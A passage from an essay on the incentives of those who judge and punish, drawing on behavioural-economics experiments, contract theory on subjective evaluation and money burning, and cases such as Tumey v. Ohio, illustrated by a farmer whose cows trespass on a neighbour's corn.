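When *k* is 1.4, the eighth act of retaliation is about 15 times as harmful as the original offence. The quarrel dies out if *k* is below 1 and continues forever at the same level if *k* is exactly 1.

*k* can reach 1.4 even if nobody is vengeful. Two neighbours may both want to return exactly the harm they received. If each overestimates the harm he suffers by 20% and underestimates the harm he does by 15%, each delivers 1.2 ÷ 0.85, or 1.41, times what he received while believing he has been fair.

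Fehr and Fischbacher's results allow two rough estimates of *k*. Recipients in the dictator game deducted 13.6 points for every 10 they had lost, so *k* is 1.36 and the harm would grow almost twelvefold over eight turns. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42 of the 48 second parties had cooperated, so they lost 30 points when a partner defected. They deducted 27.6 points on average, which makes *k* 0.92, and the harm would fall by about half over eight turns.

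These are extrapolations, because no one in the experiments could retaliate. An offender may also measure the offence differently from his victim. A defector who thinks he only kept 10 points of his own will see a 27.6-point penalty as nearly three times the offence, and may feel that he is now the injured party. *Severity over source* (2026) cites research in which people judged the same punishment differently depending on whether the victim or an observer imposed it, but notes that researchers have rarely studied how offenders see it.

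The prospect of counter-punishment, in which offenders punish their punishers, can also stop victims from acting. A victim who spent 8.4 points to take 25.2 from a defector, and then lost 25.2 in return, would be 33.6 points worse off than if he had done nothing, which is more than the original 30-point loss. A bystander who spent 3.1 points and faced retaliation in the same proportion would lose about 12 over an offence that had not affected him. The possibility of retaliation can therefore lead to a long feud or to no enforcement, depending on how angry people are and how far ahead they look.

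### Punishing people who cooperated

Some people pay to punish those who did nothing wrong, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, four of the 48 victims planned a deduction for a partner who cooperated, and seven of the 46 bystanders would have punished a cooperator whose partner had also cooperated. When Goeschl and Jarke repeated the experiment, the figures were three and five out of 22. Bystanders punished cooperators more often both times, though the numbers are too small to prove much.

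Goeschl and Jarke also charged some participants a fee if they wanted their penalty to depend on what the target had done, much as a judge has to spend time finding out the facts. With the fee at 10 points, 33% of bystanders punished a cooperator whose partner had cooperated, while 13% of victims punished a cooperator. These bystanders took no more care than victims to punish the right person, although an outsider with no grudge may be less likely to inflate a penalty.

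People who punish cooperators may envy them or resent being shown up. *Justine Effect* reports an experiment in which the most self-sacrificing players were punished significantly more often than players who gave slightly more than the median. Their punishers had typically given less. Hechler and Kessler cite earlier work by Herrmann and colleagues showing that people will harm cooperators where norms of cooperation are absent.

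Punishing people who cooperated weakens deterrence in the same way as a wrongful conviction. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, it offset 8% of the average penalty that victims imposed for defecting and 19% of the average penalty that bystanders imposed.

### Keeping the peace without a judge

Locke thought that people in a state of nature could mostly live in peace, and Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma experiment lends him some support. The students who played had no judge or government, but they knew who could punish them. When the victim could punish, 42 of 48 players (88%) cooperated, compared with 31 of 46 (67%) when only an outsider could. The threat of private punishment by victims kept most players cooperating, and it may have been convincing because victims might punish severely, which is also what makes them poor judges.

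Bystanders have a different advantage, which is that other people learn more from their penalties. In two experiments reported in *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020), onlookers saw either a third party or the victim punish an unfair division. Those who saw a third party do it were more likely to conclude that unfair division was unusual and unacceptable, and they were less selfish when their own turn came. A penalty from the victim could just be revenge, so it gives onlookers less information about the rule.

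In *Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature*, Barrett (2019) uses game theory and experiments on punishment in groups to compare Hobbes's view with Locke's. On this analysis, people need a government to keep the peace among those who disagree about morality, not to keep the wicked or the relentlessly selfish in line.

That would explain why private punishment works so well in the prisoner's dilemma, where everybody knows exactly what a defector did and hardly anyone would defend it. But the farmer and his neighbour disagree about who caused the gap in the hedge. If the neighbour believes it was the farmer's fault, he will think it fair to shut the farmer's cows in the pound. If the farmer believes the neighbour broke the hedge, he will see this as theft and feel entitled to punish it.

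## Where the penalty goes

A farmer who finds a neighbour's cows in his corn is often the only witness. Even an impartial judge from the next village might have only the farmer's word to go on, so taking the verdict away from the injured party would not help much. An alternative is to let the farmer judge the case but not collect the penalty.

### Why nobody should believe a judge who keeps the fine

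Employers have the same problem when they judge work that a court could not assess, such as whether a shop assistant was kind to customers. Suppose an employer promises a $20 bonus for good work, and she alone decides whether the work was good. She pays $20 if she reports good work and nothing if she reports bad work. The employee has already finished by then, so she gains nothing from honesty and always reports bad work. The employee does not try because he foresees this.

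In the deterrence condition, the chance of convicting an innocent person, *c*, is 1. A bigger bonus does not help, because it also increases what she saves by lying. And she may not be lying, since the bargaining experiments found sincere bias in cases like this, where the facts are open to argument and the person judging them has money at stake.

Employers pay bonuses partly because they will need the same people next year. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod and Tan, 2016) reviews research on lasting relationships, in which each side behaves well for fear of what the other will do later. This works only if both sides value the relationship enough. A neighbour who is about to sell his farm has no such reason to behave well.

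### Burning the penalty

The economist W. Bentley MacLeod proposed a different remedy in 2003. The employer commits to give up the same sum whatever she reports. The employee gets all of it after a good report, but after a bad one she destroys his bonus or pays it to an outsider. Economists call both versions money burning.

In *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations*, Georgiadis derives the remedy from the employer's incentive to report whichever result costs her less. The employer will report truthfully only if her total payment is the same for every result. But if the employee always received the whole payment, his pay would never change and he would have no reason to work. So after at least one result, he must receive less than she pays, and the difference must go to neither of them.

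To see how much money has to burn, suppose that effort costs the employee $10 and that he does not mind risk. If he works, the employer sees a bad result 10% of the time. If he slacks, she sees one 60% of the time. Let *F* be the bonus he loses after a bad result. Working saves him an average of 0.6*F* − 0.1*F*, so he works if

*0.5 × F ≥ 10*

The bonus must therefore be at least $20. This is the same deterrence condition as before, with wrongful convictions at 10% and mistaken acquittals at 40%. One job in ten goes badly despite the employee's effort, so the employer burns an average of $2 per job.

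When the bonus is $20, every employee works, so anyone who loses it did his job and was unlucky. The employer can infer this, but she must still withhold the bonus, because nobody would work if she paid it after bad results.

The waste grows quickly as her evidence gets worse. If honest effort led to bad results 30% of the time, *F* would have to be $33.33, and she would burn an average of $10 per job, as much as the effort costs.

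Georgiadis also shows that when several results are possible, the employer should burn money only after the worst one, because it is the strongest sign of slacking. Suppose results can be poor, middling or good, and 30% are middling whether or not the employee works. Withholding the $20 after middling results as well as poor ones would give him no extra reason to work, but would raise the average waste from $2 to $8.

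The village could do something similar in the cattle case by taking the neighbour's word about the cows and sending the farmer's $4,000 fine to a distant church. The neighbour would then gain nothing by inventing a trespass. Such arrangements are rare, but *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information* (Bester and Münster, 2013) mentions baseball teams that fine their players and give the money to charity.

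### Spite and small preferences

Burning the money makes the employer financially indifferent between the two reports, but it doesn't give her a reason to be honest. She can still take $20 from an employee she dislikes at no cost to herself, or praise everyone to avoid awkward conversations.

This is a serious weakness when the judge is also the victim. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, the penalties were already a form of money burning, because nobody received the points that punishers took away. Most victims still paid to punish a defector. Someone who will pay to punish will certainly punish when it is free, though a charge on the punisher might deter them.

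An employee often has some idea of how well he did, and MacLeod and Tan make use of this. In what they call an authority contract, the employer reports first and the employee then responds. His pay depends only on her report, so he gains nothing by disputing it. But if his own information suggests that she lied, his response imposes a loss on her, which in practice might be a long conflict at work. This gives the employer a positive reason to tell the truth, and the conflict can be limited to cases where the employee has good evidence against her.

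This moves the original difficulty to the employee, who can start a fight out of spite because his pay does not depend on whether he does. He may also sincerely think he did better than he did, and then an honest employer would be punished as if she had lied.

### The temptation to split the money

Once the employer has reported bad work, the employee's effort can no longer change, and both would be better off sharing the $20 than burning it. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, explains why sharing it undermines the arrangement. If they always split the $20 equally, a bad report costs the employer $10 and a good one costs her $20, so she always reports bad work and the employee gets $10 whether he works or not.

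The arrangement would fail even if she never lied. A bad report would cost the employee $10 instead of $20, so working would save him only $5 on average, half of what the effort costs him. A ban on such deals would be hard to enforce, because the two people who know about the deal both profit from it.

### Selling the fine in advance

Georgiadis points out that the employer can sell the right to any withheld bonus before the work begins. This right pays $20 one time in ten, so an outsider who trusts her reports would give her $2 for it. That is what she would have burned on average. The sale also makes it harder for her and the employee to split the $20 quietly, because the buyer has a reason to object.

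But the buyer would gain by secretly paying the employer $5 to make a bad report, and the employee would gain by paying her $5 to make a good one. Because she is indifferent, any bribe is enough to change her report.

Spreading the money over many people reduces the danger. If the farmer's $4,000 goes to a village of 200 households, each household's share is $20, which is hardly worth a bribe. But whoever decides how the village spends its money may care about all $4,000.

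### Random pay

Lang shows that the contract can work without an outsider if the employee's pay is partly random and he dislikes risk more than the employer does. Suppose a good report earns him $100 for certain, and a bad one earns him a coin toss for $200 or nothing. The employer pays $100 on average either way, so if she does not mind risk, she has no reason to lie. The employee would much rather have the certain $100. If his satisfaction rises with the square root of his pay, for example, the coin toss is worth the same to him as a certain $50.

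The coin must land as soon as the employer reports. Before it lands, both parties would gain by replacing the toss with a guaranteed $75, so they would renegotiate. Once it has landed, the winner will refuse to renegotiate. Lang suggests that stock options and uncertain arbitration can play the same role.

Random pay seems less suitable for fines. The neighbour and the farmer would have to toss a coin for $4,000 whenever the neighbour reported a trespass. This would not punish a farmer who enjoys gambling, and a guilty farmer would win $4,000 half the time. A spiteful neighbour could also still make false reports without losing money on average.

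### Dismissal

Bester and Münster argue that firing the employee usually works better than burning money. In their model, an employer who fires someone before a project is finished loses part of the project's value. Suppose that a successful project is worth $100 to her and a failing one $20, and that firing the employee halves either value. The contract lets her keep his $20 bonus only if she fires him. Falsely reporting that a successful project is failing would save her $20 but cost her $50, while honestly reporting that a project is failing would save her $20 and cost her $10.

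She therefore does better by telling the truth in both cases. Burning money cannot create this incentive, because a burned dollar costs her the same whether the employee succeeded or failed. She would also falsely report a successful employee only if spite were worth more than $30 to her.

The threat is weak if the employer would lose only a small share of the project's value by firing the employee. Bester and Münster find that she may then have to burn some money as well. If that share grows as the project goes on, she can avoid burning money by waiting to report until the share is large enough. They also find that public evidence about the employee's performance, even if unreliable, makes honest reporting easier to secure.

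Dismissal works because an employer loses more by acting on a false accusation than on a true one. With some other penalties, the accuser loses the same amount either way. If a neighbour accuses a farmer of letting cows into his corn and stops buying the farmer's milk, the neighbour loses the milk whether or not the accusation is true.

### How people respond to punishers who profit

People learn from penalties what others disapprove of. These models leave that out, because they assume people care only about how large a penalty is and how likely they are to pay it. What people learn depends on who profits from the penalty. *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao, 2013) found that when people knew an enforcer could make money by punishing, they no longer took punishment as a sign that someone had broken a rule, and it influenced their behaviour much less.

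In *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, Xiao and Tan (2013) let a third party punish a player who had sent either a true or a false message. When third parties could profit from punishing, most punished the sender whether or not he had lied. When they also had to explain their decisions, most punished only liars. Requiring enforcers to give reasons may therefore help even when they keep the money.

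In *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) tested whether it matters who benefits from a penalty. They put 883 people in the United Kingdom into groups of three. One player, the chooser, picked between two projects. The equal project paid everyone £8. The unequal project paid the chooser and one other player £12 each, and the third player £6. Before the chooser picked, a punisher could attach a £2 fee to the unequal project for each of its two winners.

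In one version the punisher was the player who would be left with £6, so he gained if the fee changed the chooser's mind. In the other version the punisher was one of the £12 winners, and only the third player could gain. The chooser faced the same payoffs in both versions and would earn more from the unequal project even after paying the fee.

| | Punisher could gain | Only the third player could gain |
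|---|---|---|
| Punishers who imposed the fee | 48.6% | 24.5% |
| Choosers who picked the equal project without a fee | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| Choosers who picked the equal project with a fee | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Choosers who switched to the equal project because of the fee | 14.1% | 20.9% |
| Choosers who switched away from it because of the fee | 13.4% | 4.1% |

The fee made the equal project more popular only when the punisher had nothing to gain. When he could gain, about as many choosers switched away from the equal project as switched to it. Other participants rated how appropriate each choice was on a five-point scale. When the punisher could gain, the fee reduced the equal project's lead over the selfish choice from 1.75 points to 0.73, so people saw the selfish choice as less shameful once he charged a fee for it. When he had nothing to gain, the lead barely changed, from 1.44 to 1.38.

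Nobody kept the fee in this experiment, so burning a penalty does not necessarily make the punisher look disinterested. A neighbour who fines a farmer for letting cows into his corn still has a selfish reason to do so, even if he gives the money to a church. Choosers responded better to the other punishers, who had no selfish reason to impose the fee and stood to lose £2 by imposing it. They may have respected these punishers' lack of self-interest, their willingness to pay, or both, and the experiment does not show which.

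Payment can also make people less willing to punish. Rai (2022), in *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment*, ran four experiments with 1,495 American adults. In a game with real money, the share of people willing to punish unfair offers fell by nearly half when they were offered a bonus for doing so. Participants also thought less of punishers who accepted payment. Large enough payments restored people's willingness to punish, as did telling them that paid punishment would still make them look virtuous.

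Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, looked instead at the people facing punishment. They gave 950 Americans $20 each to keep or split equally with another player. Some had no punisher. Others faced one who could take $5 or $10 from them whether or not they shared. About 58% shared when there was no punisher and 59% when the punisher was unpaid, but only 49% shared when they knew the punisher would receive a bonus for taking their money.

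In a 12-round version with 668 people, the bonus was five cents. Paid punishers took money 72% of the time from players who kept everything and 23% of the time from players who had shared, compared with 51% and 8% for unpaid punishers. The extra punishment contrasts with Rai's earlier result, and five cents is a small payment, so it is unclear how a bonus affects punishers in general.

By the deterrence condition, paid punishers should have encouraged slightly more sharing than unpaid ones. The bracket *(1 − a − c)* was 0.49 for paid punishers and 0.43 for unpaid punishers, so sharing reduced a player's expected penalty by more when the punisher was paid. But players shared less when the punisher was paid, starting in the first round, before they had any experience of paid punishers.

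Good behaviour by the punisher did not remove this distrust. In another experiment, 994 people played eight rounds against a computer that always fined players who kept everything and never fined those who shared. Sharing increased over time whether players thought the punisher was paid or unpaid, but the gap between the two groups did not close. The gap disappeared in an experiment with 1,011 people when the rules allowed punishers to fine only players who kept everything. Across these four experiments, the odds that a given player would share were about a fifth as high with a paid punisher as with an unpaid one.

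Heavier fines might change the results. Keeping everything gained a player $10, and the largest fine was also $10, so even a perfect punisher could not make sharing more profitable than keeping. A $30 fine might make selfish people share, no matter who profits from it. The experimenters also paid punishers a bonus instead of giving them the fine, so the experiments do not directly test judges who keep the fines they impose.

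People who stand to benefit from cooperation may ask for a paid punisher even when they could expect to earn more without one. Alam and Rai asked 399 recipients to choose the arrangement that would earn them the most, and 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Recipients could expect $4.73 with a paid punisher who imposed the $10 fine, and $5.84 with no punisher. In a separate survey of 286 people, 63% thought recipients would earn more with a paid punisher.

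### A mayor paid to convict

During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people for possessing alcohol and paid them a fee for each conviction but nothing for an acquittal. The mayor of North College Hill fined Ed Tumey $100 and collected $12 for himself. Between May and December 1923, the mayor earned $696.35 from liquor cases on top of his salary. Over the same period, his court took more than $20,000 in fines, which the state and the village shared.

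The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), although the evidence against Tumey was strong. It objected both to the $12 the mayor received for convicting him and to the village's share of the fines, because the mayor was responsible for the village's finances. So paying a fine into public funds does not make the judge independent if he has to balance the budget. A regulator that relied on fines from AI developers would have the same conflict of interest.

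American police forces still profit from penalties through civil asset forfeiture, which lets them seize property they suspect is connected with crime, often without a conviction. Alam and Rai cite a finding that police seize more this way than burglars and thieves steal. That does not show how many of the seizures were unjustified, since some of the property may have come from crime. But like the employer who keeps the bonus, an agency that keeps what it seizes has a reason to find guilt.

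### Paying victims from a separate fund

If the neighbour gets none of the $4,000, somebody still has to pay for his corn. Locke treated reparation and punishment as separate rights, and a fund can keep the payments separate too. The farmer pays his fine into the fund, and the fund pays the neighbour for the damage whether or not the farmer is convicted.

The harm-based penalty would raise exactly enough money. For every four trespasses, the fund collects one $4,000 fine on average and pays four victims $1,000 each. In general, it collects

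*p × (h / p) = h*

per violation, which equals the harm. If victims kept the fines instead, one of the four would make a profit of $3,000 and the other three would get nothing. A neighbour who could make $3,000 from a trespass might even start leaving his own gate open.

This calculation leaves out running costs, and a fund that collected smaller fines would need money from taxes. The managers of a fund that depends on fines have a reason to want convictions, so they should not choose or pay the judge. The US Crime Victims Fund gets most of its money from penalties on federal offenders. Britain compensates victims of violent crime from taxes, even if the police never find the attacker.

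The neighbour could still exaggerate his losses, so someone without a stake has to value the damage, as arbitrators do at the World Trade Organization. This should be easier than deciding whose cows caused it, because anyone can inspect the trampled corn. But once the fund has paid him, the neighbour has less reason to help catch the culprit. The fund could require him to report what he saw before it pays him, as long as the payment does not depend on the verdict.

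Prompt compensation might also make victims less vengeful. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' game, where the experimenters paid the compensation much as a fund would, victims most often took it and left the offender's money alone. A neighbour who has already been paid for his corn may judge the farmer more calmly. That would help with spite, which burning the fine does not remove.

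## What it costs to impose a sanction

A neighbour who gets none of the farmer's fine can still accuse him out of spite. The village could discourage this by charging for accusations. Someone who has to pay $100 to accuse the farmer will do so only if the accusation is worth more than $100 to him, whether in satisfaction or in the hope of a better hedge next year. If *v* is what an accusation is worth to the accuser and *k* is the charge, he goes ahead when

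*v > k*

Suppose villagers would make 100 accusations a year if accusing were free, 80 honest and 20 spiteful. An honest accusation is worth between $0 and $400 to the person making it, and a spiteful one between $0 and $100, with every value in each range equally common. As before, the fine is $4,000, the neighbour can trace the cows one time in four, and mending the hedge costs $700.

| Charge | Honest accusations | Spiteful accusations | Average fine for leaving the gap |
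|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | $1,000 |
| $50 | 70 | 10 | $875 |
| $100 | 60 | 0 | $750 |
| $150 | 50 | 0 | $625 |

A $100 charge for making an accusation stops every spiteful accusation and a quarter of the honest ones. The farmer still mends his hedge, because mending it costs him $700 and leaving the gap would cost him $750. Once the charge passes $120, so many honest neighbours stay silent that leaving the gap becomes cheaper than mending it.

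The charge does less harm if the village refunds it whenever the judge upholds the accusation. Suppose the judge gets one case in five wrong, whether the accusation is true or false. A $125 deposit then costs a spiteful accuser $100 on average, because he loses it four times in five, but it costs an honest accuser only $25. It still stops every spiteful accusation, and stops only five of the 80 honest ones. The judge should not keep the forfeited deposits, because he would then earn more by rejecting accusations.

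The flat charge works only if spite is worth less to accusers than an honest grievance. If spiteful accusations were worth up to $600, a $100 charge would stop about three of the 20 spiteful accusations and 20 of the 80 honest ones. The spiteful share of all accusations would rise from 20% to 22%.

### How people respond to the price of punishment

*Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?* (Anderson and Putterman, 2003) tested how much punishment people buy at different prices. The 216 students played in groups of three, and each had $10 in laboratory money to keep or put into a group account. Every dollar in the account paid 60 cents to each member, so contributing a dollar helped the group but lost the contributor 40 cents. Students then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce the others' earnings. The price of taking away a dollar varied at random. Nobody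 met the same person twice, so punishing someone could not make that person treat the punisher better later.

When punishment was free, students took an average of just over $3 from each of the other members. They took $1.95 when each dollar taken cost them 5 cents, $0.49 when it cost 60 cents, and $0.38 when it cost $1.20.

Charging for punishment did not make it more accurate. About 24% of free punishments fell on the group's highest contributor, or someone tied for highest, compared with 22.7% of punishments that cost money.

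Differences between people may explain this. Anderson and Putterman used a statistical analysis to sort the students into three types. About 31% hardly ever punished, and 47% mostly punished people who had contributed too little. The other 22% punished often and, unless punishment was free, with little regard for what the target had contributed. Higher prices discouraged these indiscriminate punishers less than the careful ones, whereas a fee meant to deter spite would need to discourage them more.

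Some people will pay more to punish someone than that person loses. Of the 72 students who could pay $1.20 to cut another player's earnings by $1, 14 did so at least once, usually to punish someone who had contributed no more than they had. They can't have been trying to catch up with richer players, because every dollar they took away left them 20 cents further behind.

The price did limit how much money punishment destroyed. Anderson and Putterman used three ranges of prices, and the losses here include both what players took from each other and what they paid to do it:

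| Price of taking away $1 | Average contribution | Average loss to punishment | Average final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 cents | $6.76 | $4.05 | $11.36 |
| 30 to 70 cents | $6.34 | $1.10 | $13.97 |
| 0 to 120 cents | $6.31 | $2.62 | $12.44 |

Each player would have earned $10 if nobody had contributed anything, and $18 if everybody had contributed everything and nobody had punished. Students contributed about 40 cents more when punishment was cheapest than when it cost 30 to 70 cents, but they lost almost $3 more to punishment.

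### Paying to accuse under a fixed rule

A charge may work better when the accuser does not also decide who is guilty. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) paired 202 students as investors and advisers. The adviser knew that a hidden number lay between 26 and 50, while the investor knew only that it lay between 1 and 100. Investors did best if they guessed the number to within 10, but advisers earned more the higher the investor guessed.

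In some sessions, investors could agree in advance to pay 10 points to have the adviser fined 25 points if their investment failed. The fine applied only if the advice had missed the number by more than 10, and the investor received none of it.

When investors did not know about the adviser's conflict of interest, the advice was on average 20 away from the honest estimate of 38, with or without the threat of a fine. When they did know, it was 15 away without the threat and 10 away with it. The difference between 15 and 10 could be due to chance, but advice in the group with both disclosure and fines was significantly closer to the honest estimate than in the other three groups combined.

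If the fine worked, it worked mostly as a threat, because only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict signed up to pay for it. An adviser who raised the investor's guess by 20 gained eight points, while a 15% chance of a 25-point fine meant an expected loss of less than four. Advisers who correctly predicted how few investors would sign up would have kept exaggerating.

Making an accusation can also take effort. *Communicating Subjective Evaluations* (Lang, 2014) models an employer who can spend time justifying her report on an employee. The justification rules out some lies, though it does not prove that the report is true. If a client has praised an analyst to her face, for example, her bosses cannot justify a bad report by telling her that the client complained.

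In the best contract, the employer pays a high wage without explanation after good work and writes a justification only when she reports bad work. She will write one only if the wages it saves her are worth more than the time it takes. If it takes $10 worth of her time, she will write it to withhold $20 but not to withhold $5. Small faults therefore go unpunished, and employees with good and excellent results earn the same.

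### What a costly punishment reveals about the punisher

Choosers in Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment responded better to punishers who had nothing to gain and stood to lose money by punishing. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) suggests why willingness to pay might impress people. Onlookers want to know whom they can trust, and trustworthy people may lose less by punishing. People who rely on long-term cooperation, for example, gain more from the victim's gratitude and may have more friends to protect them from retaliation.

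Suppose half of all people are trustworthy, and anyone chosen as a partner gains $10. Punishing costs some people $5 and others $15, so only those with the lower cost punish. If 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of untrustworthy people have the lower cost, then 80% of punishers are trustworthy, compared with 40% of non-punishers. If the lower cost were equally common in both groups, others could learn nothing about a person's trustworthiness from whether they punish. So a high cost alone does not make punishment a good signal. A neighbour who pays $100 to accuse the farmer must badly want him fined, but the reason could be the corn or an old grudge.

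Jordan and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which one player could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money. A second player, who knew whether he had punished, then decided how much of her own money to send him. The experimenters tripled what she sent, and he chose how much to return. Second players sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. Punishers also returned 8 percentage points more, so the extra trust was partly justified.

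Punishment lost most of its value as a signal when the first player could also share money. Punishers received only 4 percentage points more than non-punishers and were no more generous in return. People who had shared received 37 percentage points more than people who had not, and returned 22 percentage points more. The proportion who punished also fell, from 41% to 30%.

This suggests that some people punish to improve their reputation. A punisher who expects others to trust him with more money as a result may be acting in his own interest, even if he pays to punish. A judge who became more popular with every conviction would likewise have a personal interest in the verdict.

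People may also pay to punish because they feel threatened. In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) asked bystanders to guess how a player who had divided money with someone else would treat them, and paid 25 cents for each correct guess. Bystanders punished the player more when they expected worse treatment from him. In a second experiment, some bystanders learned how the player actually treated them, and how much they punished then depended mainly on that.

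Harsh punishment can also make the punisher look worse. Seubert and Böckler (2025), in *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity*, had 50 people read stories about everyday offences. In one, a handball player pushes a teammate aside, and someone else either pinches the player's arm or pulls him back so hard that he falls. Participants generally preferred the milder punishments. Someone who spends more to punish more severely may therefore seem aggressive rather than public-spirited.

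### Leaving punishment to somebody else

If punishing is costly, everyone has a reason to leave it to somebody else. Suppose that punishing the farmer is worth *v* = $500 to each villager and costs whoever does it *k* = $300, and that only one villager needs to do it. A villager will always act if he is the only one, but if there are two, each would rather the other did it.

Suppose they cannot agree who should go, and neither has a reason to act more often than the other. The stable outcome is that each acts 40% of the time. The other then does nothing 60% of the time, and 60% of $500 is $300, so acting is worth exactly what it costs. Nobody acts 36% of the time. With *n* villagers, the chance that nobody acts is

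*(k / v)^(n / (n − 1))*

The chance that nobody punishes the farmer rises from 46% with three villagers as witnesses to 57% with ten. This problem disappears if everybody knows whose job it is to punish.

In laboratory games, penalties usually add up, so extra bystanders can help even if each punishes less. In Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, two bystanders who each punished as hard as one alone would have taken 15 points more from a defector than from a cooperator, while defecting gained a player 10. Both could have punished up to a third less without making defection profitable again.

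In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) tested how far bystanders cut back on punishing, with 254 people in Newcastle, UK, and 262 in Sonipat, India. Two players had 40 points each and could send 16 to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points sent. Some pairs faced one bystander and others faced three. Each bystander could spend up to 10 points on punishing each player, and each point spent took three from that player. In a further version, the three bystanders could then punish one another at the same rate.

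A lone bystander spent an average of 4.09 points in Newcastle and 1.12 in Sonipat to punish someone who had defected against a cooperator. When there were three bystanders in Newcastle, each punished less than one alone did, but together they took about 22 points from the defector, compared with 12 for a lone bystander. Bystanders in Sonipat did not punish less in groups of three, perhaps because they already punished so little when alone.

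The table shows what players had left after punishment if their partner cooperated:

| | UK, cooperating | UK, defecting | India, cooperating | India, defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bystanders | 72 | 88 | 72 | 88 |
| One bystander | 70.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| Three bystanders | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Three who could punish one another | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.5 |

In both countries, three bystanders were enough to remove most or all of the gain from defecting. But cooperating clearly paid better than defecting only in Newcastle, and only when the bystanders could punish one another.

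Economists call punishing people for how they have punished others higher-order punishment. Bystanders in both countries often penalised peers who had been softer on a defector than they had been themselves, in 55% of cases in Newcastle and 61% in Sonipat. The two groups differed more in how often they penalised peers who had been harder on a cooperator, which they did in 45% to 48% of cases in Newcastle and 26% to 30% in Sonipat.

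Kamei and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to punish offences against strangers in societies where family ties have historically been tight, as in India. But they studied only one university in each country, which is not much evidence about national cultures, and the Indian university charges far higher fees than most others there.

Stronger incentives did not reliably produce more cooperation. In Newcastle, 67% of players cooperated when they faced one bystander, 81% when they faced three, and 63% when the three could punish one another. These differences could be due to chance. Even in the version with the strongest incentives, a player could expect to gain by cooperating only if he thought his partner was at least 59% likely to cooperate.

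Adding bystanders also made punishment more wasteful. When both Newcastle players cooperated, a lone bystander destroyed about 4 points by punishing them anyway, including the points he spent. Three bystanders who could punish one another destroyed about 20, not including points they took from each other.

### Paying for enforcement together

In these experiments, people punish one another at their own expense, which economists call peer punishment. In pool punishment, they pay in advance into a fund for hiring someone to punish offenders. A salaried authority works much the same way, except that taxes pay for it and nobody can opt out.

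Suppose punishing a trespass himself costs a villager $300 in time and risk, while a constable costs the village $3,000 a year, or $15 for each of the 200 households. Peer punishment is cheaper only if there are fewer than ten trespasses a year. If the threat of punishment stops everyone from letting their cows stray, peer punishment costs nothing, but the village still pays the constable $3,000.

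A fund makes it easier to see who is leaving the work to others, because anyone can find out which households have not paid their $15, while in a peaceful village nobody knows who would refuse to confront a trespasser. If payment is voluntary, each household would prefer to let the others pay. If 50 households refuse, the rest must pay $20 each, and more may drop out. The village can prevent this by letting the constable fine households that do not pay, which makes the subscription a tax.

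A single enforcer can also prevent several penalties from adding up to more than deterrence requires. When the three bystanders in the Newcastle experiment could punish one another, they spent 10 points between them to take 30 from someone who had defected against a cooperator, although defecting gained only 16. An official who never punished cooperators could have deterred defection with a 17-point penalty, which would have cost less than six points at the same rate.

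Groups can reduce waste without hiring anyone if they agree on whom their members may punish. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), groups voted on this in a game about contributing to a common project. No group ever allowed its members to punish high contributors. Most groups eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, and a minority never allowed any punishment.

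Participants in Anderson and Putterman's experiment did not vote on punishment rules, and almost a quarter of their punishments targeted a top contributor. Charging for punishment barely changed that share, but a rule like the one groups chose in Ertan and colleagues' study would have prevented all of those punishments. Kamei and colleagues reviewed similar experiments and report that voting for a punishment rule works when people meet repeatedly, but may work less well when group members differ from one another or meet only once.

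### Who should bear the cost

It makes sense to charge accusers a deposit when they may hold a grudge or gain from a conviction and the judge cannot easily tell whether they are lying. The deposit should be low compared with what an honest accusation is worth, and the village should refund it if the judge upholds the accusation. A flat deposit is unfair to poor accusers, because a rich neighbour can afford $100 to pursue a grudge while a poor one may be unable to pay it to complain about ruined corn. The village could avoid this by scaling the deposit to the accuser's wealth.

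Charging the judge is more dangerous, because a judge who pays $100 for every conviction saves money by acquitting. His sanctions are costly but no longer independent. In the cattle case, the farmer mends his hedge only if the judge's rates of wrongful acquittal and wrongful conviction add up to less than 30%. If the judge already convicts 10% of innocent farmers, he would remove the deterrent by acquitting 20% of guilty ones to save money.

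The judge could instead have to explain his verdicts, provided that acquittals take as much explaining as convictions. Lang's employer has to justify only her bad reports, but she saves money by making them, whereas an independent judge saves none by convicting. If one person decides both the verdict and the penalty and nobody can overrule him, charging him for each penalty may still be better than nothing, because it limits how much he punishes.

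The village as a whole benefits from mended hedges, so a common fund should pay for tracing the cows, hearing the case and carrying out the sentence. Suppose this costs $300. If the accuser had to pay it all, only a quarter of honest accusers would go ahead, and the farmer's average fine for leaving the gap would fall to $250. The accuser's deposit only has to discourage false accusations, so it can be much smaller than the cost of the case.

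## Choosing, paying and checking the independent enforcer

A judge may not be independent even if he owns no corn and collects no part of any fine. If he wants more work, he has a reason to acquit when the farmer chooses and pays him, and to convict when the neighbour does. Even a judge whom the village chooses and pays may be too afraid or too fond of the farmer to punish him.

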